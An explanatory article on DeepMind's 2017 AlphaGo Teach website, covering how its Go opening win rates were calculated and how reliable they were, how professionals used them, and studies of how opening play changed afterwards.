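# AlphaGo Teach: DeepMind's 2017 Public Tool for Studying Go Openings

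## What was AlphaGo Teach, and why did DeepMind release it?

AlphaGo Teach was a free website that showed how AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, judged about 6,000 ways of opening a game. DeepMind, the artificial intelligence company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, built AlphaGo and opened the site on 11 December 2017, a little over six months after withdrawing the program from competition. By then AlphaGo had beaten the world's strongest players, but the public could not run it. The website instead let people study a large, fixed set of AlphaGo's judgements.

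Visitors saw a Go board with coloured circles on some of the empty points. One colour marked moves that AlphaGo would play, and another marked moves that people had played from the same position. According to DeepMind's page, the number in each circle was AlphaGo's estimate of Black's percentage chance of winning after that move, so lower numbers were better for White. Clicking a circle placed the stone and showed the circles for the next turn. Visitors could follow the moves AlphaGo would play against itself, or choose human moves and see how the estimate changed.

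The site did not teach the rules, and GamesBeat's *AlphaGo Teach coaches people to play Go like Google DeepMind’s AI* warned that people unfamiliar with Go would probably get little out of it. In *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)*, pookpooi shared news of the launch on the Go forum Life in 19x19. Several forum members found that the variations would not open in Chrome, though they worked in Firefox.

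### The Go behind the tool

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid of lines. Stones never move, but a player who surrounds enemy stones removes them. Each player tries to control more of the board than the opponent by the end. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi. The tool's data file sets komi at 7.5, and the half point prevents ties.

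Players usually start in the corners, where two edges of the board help enclose territory and a few stones are enough to hold it. They then extend along the sides and contest the centre last. The opening is this first phase, which lasts roughly 30 to 50 moves.

Letters name the columns from left to right (A to T, leaving out I), and numbers name the rows from the bottom up. Players also describe a corner move by its distance from the two nearest edges, so D4 and Q4 are both 4-4 points and R16 is a 3-4 point. John Fairbairn, a long-standing collector of professional game records, wrote in *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)* that after Black played R16 and White played Q4, the tool displayed eleven next moves that humans had tried, nearly all in or around the two empty corners.

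A stone on the 4-4 point faces the sides and the centre but leaves the corner open. The opponent can play at the 3-3 point, one step diagonally towards the corner, and live there. In exchange, the owner of the 4-4 stone gets an outward-facing wall of stones. Players long regarded this 3-3 invasion as premature near the start of a game because they thought the wall was worth more than the corner, but AlphaGo often played it early.

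Standard corner sequences of this kind are called joseki. In *Active Opening Book Application for Monte-Carlo Tree Search in 19×19 Go*, Baier and Winands describe them as local sequences that players consider optimal for both sides, but say the right choice for a given whole-board position is hard to formalise. A joseki that is fair in one corner can be a poor choice if the resulting wall faces a strong enemy group across the board.

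Before AI, players settled such questions mostly by consulting game records and the opinions of strong players. GoGoD, the database that Fairbairn took over from T Mark Hall, contained 79,000 games according to the British Go Association, and search programs could show how often professionals had chosen each move in a position and how those games ended. But a few unusual moves produce a position that hardly anyone has played before, so these statistics soon stopped being useful. Professionals therefore worked through new ideas together in study groups, and everyone else relied on what strong players said. In *AlphaGo teaching*, Clark recalls a lecture on studying professional games in which the American professional Jim Kerwin showed an opening position and asked the room who was ahead.

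The answers were often hard to check. Uberdude (2017), in *Let's study AlphaGo's opening book*, described a pupil who thinks a recommended move is slow but accepts it because the teacher promises that its power will become clear with experience. In the same discussion, another amateur, dhu163, told Spight and Fairbairn that he had given up analysing openings at around first-dan level (a strong amateur grade) because he could find neither solid logic nor enough games to support a conclusion. Professionals themselves liked to say that you could play anything in the opening. A percentage on every move was new to players taught this way, whether or not it proved useful.

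### From the matches to the website

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, whom it beat 5–0 in October 2015. Silver (2016) reported the result in *Nature* as the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board. Fan later worked with DeepMind. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the audience at more than 200 million.

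At the end of December 2016, an improved version of AlphaGo appeared on two online Go servers as Magister and Master, and won all 60 of its fast games in a week. Three of those wins were against Ke Jie of China, then the world number one, according to *AlphaGo*, a catalogue of the program's games on the website of the Dutch research institute CWI. This version, AlphaGo Master, later supplied the numbers in the teaching tool. Professionals were already copying its moves. In April, Baker and Fan (2017) wrote in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, on DeepMind's site, that players of all levels were trying new strategies and often re-evaluating centuries of inherited knowledge.

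Ke Jie met AlphaGo again in May 2017 at the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China, and lost all three games, the first by half a point. On the last day, 27 May, DeepMind announced in *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) that the program would play no more matches. Its team would move on to developing general algorithms for scientific problems such as finding new medicines and cutting energy use. The American Go E-Journal (2017) called the retirement stunning.

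In the same announcement, Hassabis and Silver promised a teaching tool, which became AlphaGo Teach, that would show AlphaGo's analysis of Go positions. They said it had been among the most frequent requests of the week. They presented it partly as thanks to Go players and partly as an example of how people could use an AI system to find new knowledge in an old field, which DeepMind wanted to demonstrate more widely. Ke Jie was to be the first collaborator, through a joint study of his match.

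In the meantime, DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Shi Yue, a former world champion who saw some of them in Wuzhen, said they were how he imagined games from far in the future. DeepMind planned to publish ten a day, but according to the CWI catalogue, the last 40 came out together on 28 May.

These games were exciting but hard to learn from. A game record shows only the moves played, not the program's estimate of who was ahead or how narrowly it preferred one move to another. Strong human players had to explain the games. The American professional Michael Redmond was still publishing video commentaries on the set in October, when the American Go E-Journal carried his analysis of the twelfth game, which featured "another of these 3-3 invasions". A tool that gave numerical scores for both AlphaGo's move and the human move it rejected would supply some of the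 missing information.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the finished tool during a visit to Shanghai. *Google Rolls Out AlphaGo Program to Teach Humans to Play Go* (Chen, 2017) reported his remarks on 5 December and described the tool as if it were already out, but the public site opened six days later. Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and co-author of the AlphaGo papers, announced the opening on Facebook, and Fan Hui did the same on the Chinese network Weibo. Yicai Global collected the first reactions from Chinese professionals. Ke Jie reposted Fan's message and said he would learn the game from scratch. Chang Hao, a former world champion, was more measured, saying that the tool might not be the "standard answer" but that it opened a vast space to explore.

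### Why Master and not Zero

By launch day AlphaGo Master was no longer DeepMind's best Go program. In October 2017 the company had published AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play without any human games and beat Master 89–11. In a post that pookpooi copied to the forum in Chinese and in translation, Huang gave the timetable for submitting to *Nature*, which published the Zero paper, as one reason for using the older version.

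Huang did not elaborate. Most likely, DeepMind had to finalize the tool's contents before the work on Zero was published. Switching to Zero afterwards would have been slow. The tool held about 370,000 positions, and at Huang's figure of about ten minutes each, a single machine would have needed around seven years to evaluate them again. DeepMind had many machines, though, so the time required may have mattered less than the wish to finish the tool.

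Three days before the launch, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that Zero and Master, the older version that beat Ke Jie, had a similar "taste", particularly in how they played around 3-3 invasions, though Master was quicker to fight. Their first moves differed. Uberdude noted that Master still sometimes began on the 3-4 point, while Zero kept to 4-4. A forum member called jeromie took this disagreement as a reason not to treat the tool's choices as settled theory. That seems right for fine distinctions between moves. But for a player checking whether an old joseki was badly wrong, a program that had won 60 straight games against professionals was still a far stronger adviser than anyone had consulted before.

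### What DeepMind kept back

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo or the weights of its neural networks, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that hold most of the program's skill. Visitors could follow only the branches that DeepMind had prepared and could not enter their own positions.

On 28 May, the day after DeepMind promised the tool, forum member hydrogenpi7 started a discussion titled *Maybe the upcoming AlphaGo Teaching Tool is not what it seem* (hydrogenpi7 and hyperpape, 2017). He argued that a tool that analysed any position on request would be almost as good as a copy of AlphaGo, and that DeepMind would not offer one because it was unwilling to part with AlphaGo. He was nearly right in expecting a web page limited to a library of existing games, but wrong to fear that only top professionals would get access.

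Others in the discussion were less troubled. One member, hyperpape, also expected a very limited tool, but pointed to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Ordinary players never got to use Deep Blue, but some years later free chess programs on laptops were stronger. DeepMind had also promised a paper detailed enough for other developers to build on. Another member thought the complaints were excessive because nobody was entitled to a company's source code.

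On launch day, jeromie observed that the tool could not show how to punish an opponent's move outside the prepared branches, which is when most players want help. The site recommended moves without explaining them, which reminded gowan, an older player, of his early years of copying professional moves he did not understand. He also doubted that it would cover the openings of weak players at all. Players who wanted a program to analyze their own games had to wait for ones that anyone could run, such as the open-source ELF OpenGo, which Facebook AI (2019) reported almost every competitive Korean professional was using.

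### Ke Jie's study and the surviving copies

It is unclear whether Ke Jie's study of his match was ever released. The CWI catalogue includes Fan Hui's commentaries on the Lee Sedol games and three self-play games with comments by Gu Li, Zhou Ruiyang and Fan, but nothing by Ke Jie on his match. The catalogue is mainly a collection of game records, so it could easily lack an article or video. In December 2017, forum members wondered whether Ke Jie had begun to play so much like AlphaGo because he had early access to the tool. They had no evidence, and within weeks he was complaining that he had lost his lead in the opening because of the tool.

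The website's status is also uncertain. A University of Alberta course page still linked to it in April 2024, but the link may not have worked. In August 2026, DeepMind's page about AlphaGo covered the matches and the later programs but did not mention the teaching tool.

The whole tree of openings was also available as a single file of about 7 megabytes, "book.sgf", so the contents are more likely to last than the site. SGF is the standard plain-text format for Go games. AkitaOnRails' *Frank GO* (2026) explains that it stores each move as a coordinate and allows branching variations and comments, and that every Go client can read it. On the first day, one player whose browser would not show the variations found them by loading the file into another program. Anyone who saved the file can still view the variations this way without DeepMind's server.

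Forum members also made smaller copies. On launch day, dhu163 picked out the moves that surprised him, and he later shared them on the forum as a 6-kilobyte file, which other members downloaded more than a thousand times. Years after the launch, a member who had joined in October 2019 wrote in the thread *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)* that she was having a lot of fun exploring the tool. She had copied all the tool's variations from one four-move opening to a public board on the Go server OGS, and had used KataGo, a newer open-source program, to play some of AlphaGo's unfinished openings to the end of the game.

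## How were the win rates calculated, and what do they tell a player?

DeepMind built AlphaGo Teach by collecting openings that people had played, then having AlphaGo evaluate and extend them. The openings came from 231,000 human games and 75 games that AlphaGo had played against people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind’s champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017). DeepMind took about 6,000 of the most popular opening sequences. It described the tool as a comparison with both professional and amateur players, so the source games were not all professional.

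According to Aja Huang's launch announcement, which pookpooi copied to the forum, AlphaGo Master searched each position for nearly ten minutes, or 10 million simulations, to produce a win rate and a recommended move. It also continued every opening variation for 20 moves, playing both colours. With AlphaGo's moves included, the tree had about 20,000 branches and 370,000 positions. Six thousand continuations of 20 moves account for only 120,000 positions, so many of the others probably come from points partway through a human opening where AlphaGo preferred a different move.

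AlphaGo searched each position for ten minutes, which adds up to the seven machine-years mentioned earlier. That was a long search by its standards. A forum member called sorin estimated that it usually took one or two minutes a move against Ke Jie, and AlphaGo Zero's training games used only 1,600 simulations per move.

The 20,000 branches cover the whole board, while a joseki covers one corner, so some press reports were wrong to call them "20,000 joseki". The same joseki can appear in many branches, and two branches may differ only in their last few moves.

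### How AlphaGo evaluated a position

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives estimates of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. No program can check every continuation, so AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow the search. In the 2016 version, a policy network trained on the moves of strong human players gave each legal move a probability, and a value network estimated which side would win from a given position.

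The search builds a tree of continuations from the current position. Each simulation starts at the top and follows one move after another until it reaches a position at the edge of the tree. At every step it takes the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √(N_all) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move. N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N_all is the number that have tried any move from the same position, and c is a constant that controls how widely the program explores. The second term is a bonus for promising moves that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N grows.

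Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations (all figures here are invented). Move A has P = 0.5 and an average result of 0 over 80 simulations. Move B has P = 0.1 and an average result of 0.03 over 20. A's total is 0.062 and B's is 0.078, so the next simulation tries B, even though A has been tried more often.

When the search reaches a new position at the edge of the tree, the program evaluates it and includes the result in the average for every move that led there. A move's win rate is this average, Q, converted to a percentage with the formula 50 × (1 + Q). The 2016 program resigned at an average of −0.8, which converts to a 10% chance of winning.

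In that version, half of each evaluation came from the value network and half from a rollout, a quick game played from the new position to the end by a cruder policy. This policy took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, but predicted the expert's move only 24% of the time, compared with 57% for the network. Silver, Huang and colleagues found that the equal mixture played better than either method alone.

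Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that Master already had AlphaGo Zero's design, with a single network that produced both the move probabilities and the value. Unlike Zero, Master still used rollouts (quick playouts of the game) and some handcrafted inputs, and it began its training on human games. The tool's win rates therefore combine the network's evaluations with the results of rollouts. As lightvector pointed out in *AlphaGo win %*, nobody outside DeepMind knew in what proportion, because the company had published little about the versions between the first AlphaGo and Zero.

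### What the percentage predicts

Forum member Bill Spight asked what AlphaGo was simulating in DeepMind's "10 million simulations". In reply, lightvector explained that a simulation is one pass down the search tree with an evaluation at the bottom, and that it "doesn't have to be a simulation of anything". The win rate is an average of these evaluations and is not directly the probability of any event.

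The win rate is still connected to real games. Training adjusts the network to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the actual winner of self-play games, and predicting the average result minimizes that difference. If AlphaGo would win two-thirds of its games against itself from a certain kind of position, the network should learn to output about two-thirds. Another member, moha, concluded that the tool's figures should be close to the results of a thousand games between Master and itself. Spight replied that DeepMind had not played those games.

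The tool gives Black a little under 47% on the empty board. This agrees reasonably well with a figure noted by a member of pookpooi's thread, that Black reportedly won 45% of AlphaGo's self-play games, though the comparison tests only one position. The percentages apply to games between two players of Master's strength, so an amateur with a 60% position will not win 60% of the time against a stronger opponent. A perfect program would rate every position as either 0 or 100.

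### Reading the display

All the win rates are Black's. Every first move has a win rate below 50%, because komi, the points White receives for moving second, slightly outweighs the advantage of moving first. The best first move, the 4-4 point, has a win rate of 47.1%.

A game from the online series between Master, playing Black, and Ke Jie shows how to read a change in win rate. A member called Baywa looked up the game in the tool and reported in pookpooi's thread that Ke Jie's move 22, at M4, had raised Black's win rate to 49.9%. The suggested alternative, defending the lower-left corner, would have kept it at 47.7%. Ke Jie wanted Black's win rate to be low, so his move was 2.2 percentage points worse for him than the alternative. The game was now about even, and White had lost the small advantage that komi gives. The tool didn't explain why the move was worse, but Uberdude suggested a reason: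 White later had to answer a slide into that corner, which he thought more painful than defending it at once.

Baywa also noticed that Master did not always play the move with the best win rate. This is partly because AlphaGo ends its search by choosing the move that the most simulations have tried, even if another has a higher average. In the invented example above, it would play A. B has a better average, but it is based on only 20 simulations, and further search might find a strong answer to it.

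DeepMind explained on the site that it had calculated each win rate with a separate search from the position after the move, so the win rates are not the averages that AlphaGo compared when it chose a move. Master's search also used rollouts that were partly random, and it rotated or reflected the board at random before each network evaluation. DeepMind warned that a second run might choose a different move of similar value.

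The colours can also mislead. Uberdude reviewed one of Master's games in *lets review master*, a thread that dhu163 (2017) started, and found the site's colour key inaccurate for these games. The colour labelled as human moves showed whichever move was played in the game, even if Master played it, and the other colour showed the suggested alternative. Deep in an opening, the site usually showed only these two moves, so a player could not tell whether a third was almost as good or far worse.

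### How much is a percentage point worth?

The tool gives win rates to a tenth of a percentage point, with no margin of error. The search chooses each simulation based on earlier ones and repeatedly returns to the same few lines, so a single misjudgement can enter the average thousands of times. The simple formula for standard error assumes independent trials, such as coin flips. For ten million flips it gives the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000,000, or about 0.016 percentage points, but it is not reliable for simulations that depend on each other. A member called mitsun made this objection to the formula in a 2018 discussion of win rates in general.

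Uberdude estimated the noise from the tool's numbers. The win rate is 47.1% after Black's first move on the 4-4 point and 46.6% after White's reply in the game he was reviewing. The first figure should already account for White's best reply, so the two should agree. He guessed that the error was about half a percentage point. Flipping a coin 10,000 times would give a standard error of that size, and the tool used 1,000 times as many simulations.

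Repeated searches would reveal this kind of noise, but they might all share a mistake that comes from the network. In *On the accuracy of winrates*, Spight looked for such mistakes with a different program, Leela Elf, by comparing two analyses of one game, the second with twice as much search. If the differences between the analyses had been random, they should have switched between positive and negative about 68 times. They switched 50 times, which suggests that an error in one position tends to carry over to the next. In 11 of 137 positions, the two analyses differed by at least 3 percentage points.

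That is a single game, with far shorter searches than DeepMind used, but there is no reason to think Master's network was free of such errors. They matter less when a player compares two similar moves, because a group that the network misjudges in both positions affects both win rates. But many opening decisions are between a move that builds a wall and one that takes a corner, and the errors matter more there.

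Players disagreed about how large a gap in win rate mattered. On launch day, jeromie saw that common human moves were often about one percentage point worse than AlphaGo's choice, which he considered negligible for all but the very top players. Spight thought even 4 points might be within the margin of error, though he had not yet seen much of the tool. A year later, speaking of Go programs generally, he put the threshold at about 3. In the 2018 discussion, moha disagreed, arguing that strong programs win by accumulating advantages of a point or so, so their ranking of moves must be fairly reliable even if the percentages are not.

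The game that Uberdude reviewed supports moha's argument. The win rate of Black, the professional Zhang Ziliang, fell from 47% to 27% in 29 moves without an obvious blunder. Three of his moves lowered it by 2.3, 3.4 and 5 percentage points. But an argument about accumulated advantages only shows that small gaps are right on average, and any particular gap could still be wrong.

Even the total was hard for people to see on the board. In the same thread, lightvector looked at the final position and didn't sense that Black was behind, while Spight estimated that Black trailed by 20 to 25 points of territory.

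Attempts to convert win rates into territory gave very different answers. Fairbairn's *A pro's view on win rates* (2018) described an experiment by Ohashi Hirofumi, a Japanese professional who writes about Go programs. Ohashi added an exchange of stones worth about 2 points of territory to a position, and Leela Zero's estimated win rate rose from 48.9% to 60.4%. He inferred that 10 percentage points were worth roughly 2 points of territory at that stage, and told amateurs not to worry about a drop of that size. But when a forum member repeated the test with another version of Leela Zero, the estimate rose by only 3 percentage points. No one could run the same experiment on Master, so there is no reliable way to convert AlphaGo Teach's win rates into territory.

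The size of a drop in win rate also doesn't show how hard a mistake was to avoid. In the discussion of Ohashi's article, Uberdude gave a simple corner problem that he thought many weak amateurs would solve. Leela Zero's win rate for the wrong answer was only 2 percentage points lower than for the right one, about the same as the drop Master's evaluation gave for Ke Jie's move 22.

The win rates also reflect how Master tended to play. Spight gave the example of an approach to a corner that scored 2 points better than a pincer, a move that attacks an approaching stone from the other side. Master played fewer pincers than humans do, but in the few published games AlphaGo Zero seemed to play them where Master did not. Spight suggested that Zero, being stronger, might rank the pincer above the approach. But moha thought that Zero's strength came mostly from deeper reading, and that a student lost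 little by following Master because no better teacher was available.

Win rate differences of less than a percentage point are best ignored. Larger ones are worth investigating, especially if they recur in related positions. Extreme win rates were easier to trust. When the figure was well outside the 40–60% range, lightvector found that he usually disliked the losing side's position too.

### Amateur games, missing reasons and unfinished lines

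John Fairbairn, who collects game records, compared the eleven human moves that the tool showed after Black R16 and White Q4 with about 90,000 professional games. The professionals had tried 21 moves, but never O3, one of the tool's eleven. He concluded that most of the source games were probably by amateurs, and worried that wins against weak players had distorted the percentages. A member called yoyoma replied that Master had evaluated every position itself, so the percentages did not depend on who had played the games or who had won. That answers Fairbairn's worry about the percentages, but the choice of games still affected which positions the tool contained. After R16 and Q4, it lacked eleven of the moves that professionals had tried.

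The tool's lack of explanations was a harder criticism to answer. Earlier in 2017, Baker and Fan had explained some of AlphaGo's choices in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, published on DeepMind's site. In one complex joseki, for example, AlphaGo let Black build a powerful wall because White's next approach would make the wall less valuable than it looked. The tool would have given only a win rate for such a choice, leaving the student to work out the reason.

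Users could sometimes infer a reason by comparing positions. In Spight and Fairbairn's discussion of the opening book, Spight asked whether an earlier exchange of moves in the lower left had caused one poor result for Black. Uberdude found that the tool also included the same position without the exchange. In that position, Black was 6 points worse off than in an alternative line, rather than 9, so the exchange accounted for about a third of the deficit. This method works only when both positions are in the tree.

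AlphaGo's continuations often stopped too soon to be useful. Uberdude complained to Spight and Fairbairn that many main lines were "just 15 moves of 3-3 invasions". He wanted to see the later play that would show why the resulting walls were worth less than people thought. In the Zhang game, the tool recommended a Black move at P2 in the corner. In the continuation, White answered P2 but played elsewhere after Black's next move, and the line stopped before Black had used P2. Uberdude had to invent a sequence to show what the move might have been for.

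The tool gave no information about moves outside its branches, and this was a greater limitation because it stored whole-board positions. One unfamiliar stone in a distant corner could put a player outside the tree, even if the local sequence was still in the file. A player who remembered that an opening was bad also had to know how to exploit it. In pookpooi's thread, EdLee argued that if punishing an opening requires a player three handicap stones stronger than the best human, people can happily keep playing it against each other.

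## How did professionals use the tool, and how did opening play change?

Nine days after AlphaGo Teach opened, Ke Jie began the final of an international tournament, the Xinao Cup, against a lower-ranked Chinese professional, Peng Liyao. In *The Reign of Ke Jie*, a forum thread about Ke Jie's career, WindCaliber thought most people expected him to win. He did, but only by 3–2. *1st Xinao Cup, Main tournament*, on the CWI website, shows that Peng resigned the first two games, then won the next two by 1.5 points and half a point. Ke Jie won the last game, on 26 December 2017, by 1.5 points.

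In an interview afterwards with the Chinese site Sina, translated by a Reddit user, Ke Jie said that Peng had learned the tool's variations by heart, which gave him a headache. Before the tool came out, Ke had thought his own openings were ahead of their time. Now, he said, the gap between professionals had narrowed and he could no longer get a lead in the opening. For the fifth game he departed from AlphaGo's suggestions and combined another AI program's moves with his own ideas. He didn't think this had worked, and he expected AI programs to give his opening a low rating.

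This is the best evidence that a professional prepared for an important match with the tool, though it comes from Peng's opponent, Ke Jie. Nobody could memorise 370,000 positions in nine days, but Peng needed only the lines that Ke Jie was likely to play. It is unclear from the results how much the tool helped him. Ke Jie won the first two games, when Peng had already had the tool for over a week, and Ke Jie also won the game whose opening he himself liked least.

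Ke Jie may have had more to lose than most from the tool's release, because he had already seen some of AlphaGo's evaluations and the tool gave every other professional the same kind of information about thousands of openings. By autumn 2017 DeepMind had published videos in which he and Fan Hui reviewed his play against AlphaGo, probably as part of the joint study it had promised in May. Uberdude, discussing the videos with lichigo and pookpooi in *The Reign of Ke Jie*, summarised the criticism of four of Ke Jie's moves in the first Wuzhen game. The moves lowered his chance of winning by 3, 2, 2 and 3 percentage points, which raised AlphaGo's from about 55% to 65%. Ke Jie accepted the criticism and said he knew the result was bad for him.

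Detailed accounts by other professionals are scarce, at least in Chinese and English. In Spight and Fairbairn's discussion of the opening book, Shaddy, an amateur, reported asking a professional about one of the tool's corner lines. The professional's study group had decided that it really was better for White than the old joseki, partly because it gave White a useful threat to cut. Aja Huang shared another of the tool's lines on Facebook with Cho Hyeyeon, a Korean 9-dan. Professionals also wrote books about the new openings. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) mentions *Fuseki Revolution*, in which Shibano describes how techniques invented by AI replaced standard moves. Shibano's book is about AI in general, however, and no well-known book or course seems to have used the tool as its main source.

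### What Master's games had already changed

The early 3-3 invasion was the most noticeable new opening move, and professionals were playing it well before the tool appeared. In April 2017, Baker and Fan listed it among AlphaGo's innovations. That spring, Uberdude noted in *The Reign of Ke Jie* that Ke Jie was using it in serious Chinese league games. Uberdude couldn't tell whether Ke Jie thought it was the best move or was experimenting before his match with AlphaGo. He added that Ke Jie was so strong that he might be winning in spite of the invasion.

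In the first Wuzhen game Ke Jie opened on the 3-3 point of an empty corner, a move that Hassabis and Silver said AlphaGo favoured but human players rarely chose. Later that year he invaded at 3-3 before move 10 in a game he won by 2.5 points against Park Junghwan of South Korea. By then Uberdude was calling the invasion "now-traditional" for Ke Jie. But within about two weeks Ke Jie lost to Gu Zihao in the Chinese league and to An Sungjoon in the Samsung Cup, and in both games the same complicated sequence followed the invasion.

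The defender's replies were changing too. Defenders had traditionally played a hane, a move that bends around the front of the invader's two stones. Spight suggested, in a comment that Kirby took up in *The Reign of Ke Jie*, that AlphaGo had perhaps taught players to prefer a looser knight's move. Other ideas spread directly from Master's games. Against Gu Li, Master bumped a stone straight into an enemy stone, which teachers usually discourage as crude, and the Japanese professional Kono Rin then copied the move. The corner line that Shaddy's professional approved of contains a similar bump.

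Professionals had been learning from AI for most of a year by the time the tool appeared. In October 2017, the Chinese professional Li Zhe called that year "the first year of learning Go from artificial intelligence", according to Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI* (2018).

The tool mainly showed that choosing the 3-3 invasion over an approach made little difference. Uberdude looked at a position where each player held two 4-4 points. AlphaGo's first choice was the invasion, but it was only slightly better than approaching the corner from either side, as people had always done. This was reassuring for a professional who had hesitated to invade, but it gave players who were happy with the approach little reason to switch.

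### Old joseki with numbers attached

The tool differed more from established play after the first few moves in a corner. One example came from Master's game against Jiang Weijie. White approached a corner and then left two stones loosely spaced, and the familiar answer was to place a black stone directly against one of them and cut between the two. DeepMind had revealed after Master's online games that AlphaGo rated this attachment poorly. The tool rated it 7 percentage points worse for Black than a quiet diagonal move on the second line. Uberdude called the recommended move "bizarre looking", and dhu163 said he would need a while to understand it before he used it.

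A second example shows why a player had to follow the tool's branches for more than one move. White holds a 4-4 point, Black approaches, White pincers, and Black enters the corner at 3-3. A few moves later, Black usually played a hane on the second line and then connected. The tool gave Black a 39% chance of winning after the hane and 43% after a slide along the second line, so the joseki appeared to be a mistake of 4 percentage points.

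Uberdude found that this depended on how White finished the sequence. If White made the usual solid connection, Black's win rate rose by 5 percentage points and was slightly better than after the slide. White could punish the hane only by crawling along the second line instead. In the game database he consulted, White had crawled 36 times and connected solidly more than 2,400 times. He found the same pattern in another opening, where Black's win rate was 41% after the crawl and 46.5% after the connection.

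If AlphaGo was right, Black and White had been making mistakes that roughly cancelled out. Seeing only the 39% might lead a player to abandon a joseki that was fine against almost every opponent. Anyone who also knew the crawl could gain about 5 points whenever an opponent played the hane out of habit. Peng could have got this kind of advantage from memorising the file, since it required knowing one good reply but not a deep understanding of why it worked. dhu163 still saw nothing wrong with the human joseki, which he found attractively simple, and was wary of the risky fighting the slide could lead to.

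### Openings that use a whole side

The tool's effect on openings that span two corners is harder to determine. In the Chinese opening, Black takes a 4-4 point and a 3-4 point on the same side of the board and places a third stone between them, instead of spending a move to strengthen the 3-4 corner. Beheim describes it as one of the openings that became common between 1973 and 1991, so professionals already respected it. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a commentary on AlphaGo's games against itself, Fan remarks that AlphaGo preferred this opening too, though game records don't show how strong that preference was. In one game, Black approached a white corner before completing the formation, and Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang judged that the exchange was unusual but lost nothing.

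Another opening of this kind, sanrensei, puts stones on both 4-4 points of one side and a third midway between them. It aims to build a large, loose framework facing the centre, and amateurs associate it with the Japanese professional Takemiya Masaki and his "Cosmic" style. The clearest computer evaluation comes from a later program, Elf, which a participant in the 2019 discussion *So what's wrong with sanrensei?* used to analyse a position where White had taken 3-3 points. Elf ran only 30 simulations on the third stone of sanrensei and 10,700 on its first choice, an approach to a corner, but its win rates for the two moves were about the same.

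Elf's estimate showed almost no loss for sanrensei, so its choices alone don't show that AI had refuted the opening. The estimate was rough, however, because it used only 30 simulations. Sanrensei's rarity among professionals is not good evidence of a change either, because, as Sigaty pointed out in the same discussion, it had never really been in favour.

### How much did openings change overall?

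The findings of two large studies of professional games seem at first to conflict. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, found that players rapidly converged on a few corner sequences. Beheim found only a modest, temporary change in the first moves.

Choi and colleagues collected 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board, and calculated each pattern's share of all the patterns played each year. The four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of each year's total before strong Go programs became available, and as much as 37% afterwards. One pattern that professionals had almost never played rose to 18.7%, while the previously popular patterns quickly declined.

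They also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how much a few companies dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of each pattern's share, so common patterns count far more than rare ones. For professional play, the index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular patterns that would produce the same concentration, which fell from about 200 to about 20.

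The strongest players converged most, with the ten leading patterns of 2021 making up 66.8% of play among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% among the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players are better at working out why a program's move is good and how to continue after it. That explanation fits the study group's interest in the threat that the tool's corner line gave White. But top players might also prepare more, or face opponents who do.

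Beheim studied the first two moves of 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. He rotated and reflected the records so that equivalent openings counted as one. Of 16,902 possible pairs of moves, players had used only 256, and the eight most common appeared in 90% of the games.

His measure of diversity also gives an effective number of openings:

exp(−Σ p × ln p)

where p is the share of games that begin with a given pair of moves, and the sum runs over all the pairs. If professionals played two openings equally often, the result would be 2. If they played one 90% of the time and the other 10%, it would be about 1.4. Beheim found that this number rose moderately when AI arrived, after reaching its lowest point in 2012.

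To measure the rate of change, Beheim used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the shares in one year with those in the year before. It is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose that professionals play two openings equally often one year, then switch to a 90–10 split and keep to it. The divergence is about 0.10 for the year of the switch and zero for the year after. In Beheim's data the divergence rose sharply in 2018 and later fell to its level before AlphaGo. The fall means that the first two moves stopped changing so quickly, not that professionals returned to their old openings.

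The studies can both be right because they look at different moves. Two games may begin with the same pair of 4-4 stones, then continue with an early 3-3 invasion in one and a traditional approach in the other. These openings are identical under Beheim's main measure but can differ under Choi and colleagues' measure. Beheim also examined later moves. When both players started on 4-4 points in adjacent corners, he found that the number of common continuations had grown before AI and shrank afterwards, which agrees with Choi and colleagues.

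The tool's evaluations may explain the difference. As a first move, the 3-4 point was only 0.4 percentage points worse than the 4-4 point, so professionals had little reason to give up either. Continuations inside a corner differed by 4 or 7 points, which was a much better reason to change. This is only a plausible explanation, because professionals also had other sources of advice.

Neither study isolates the effect of AlphaGo Teach. Choi and colleagues don't mention the tool and have no comparison group. They divide their data at February 2017, when the Go program Leela became publicly available. That was weeks after Master's 60 online games and ten months before the tool's release, too close together to separate the effects of the three using yearly figures. Beheim's 2018 peak fits the tool's release better, since 2018 was the first full year in which professionals could use it. But other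 programs were spreading at the same time. According to Sixth Tone, Tencent's Fine Art became the official training program of the Chinese national team in April 2018.

### The fear of a rigid opening book

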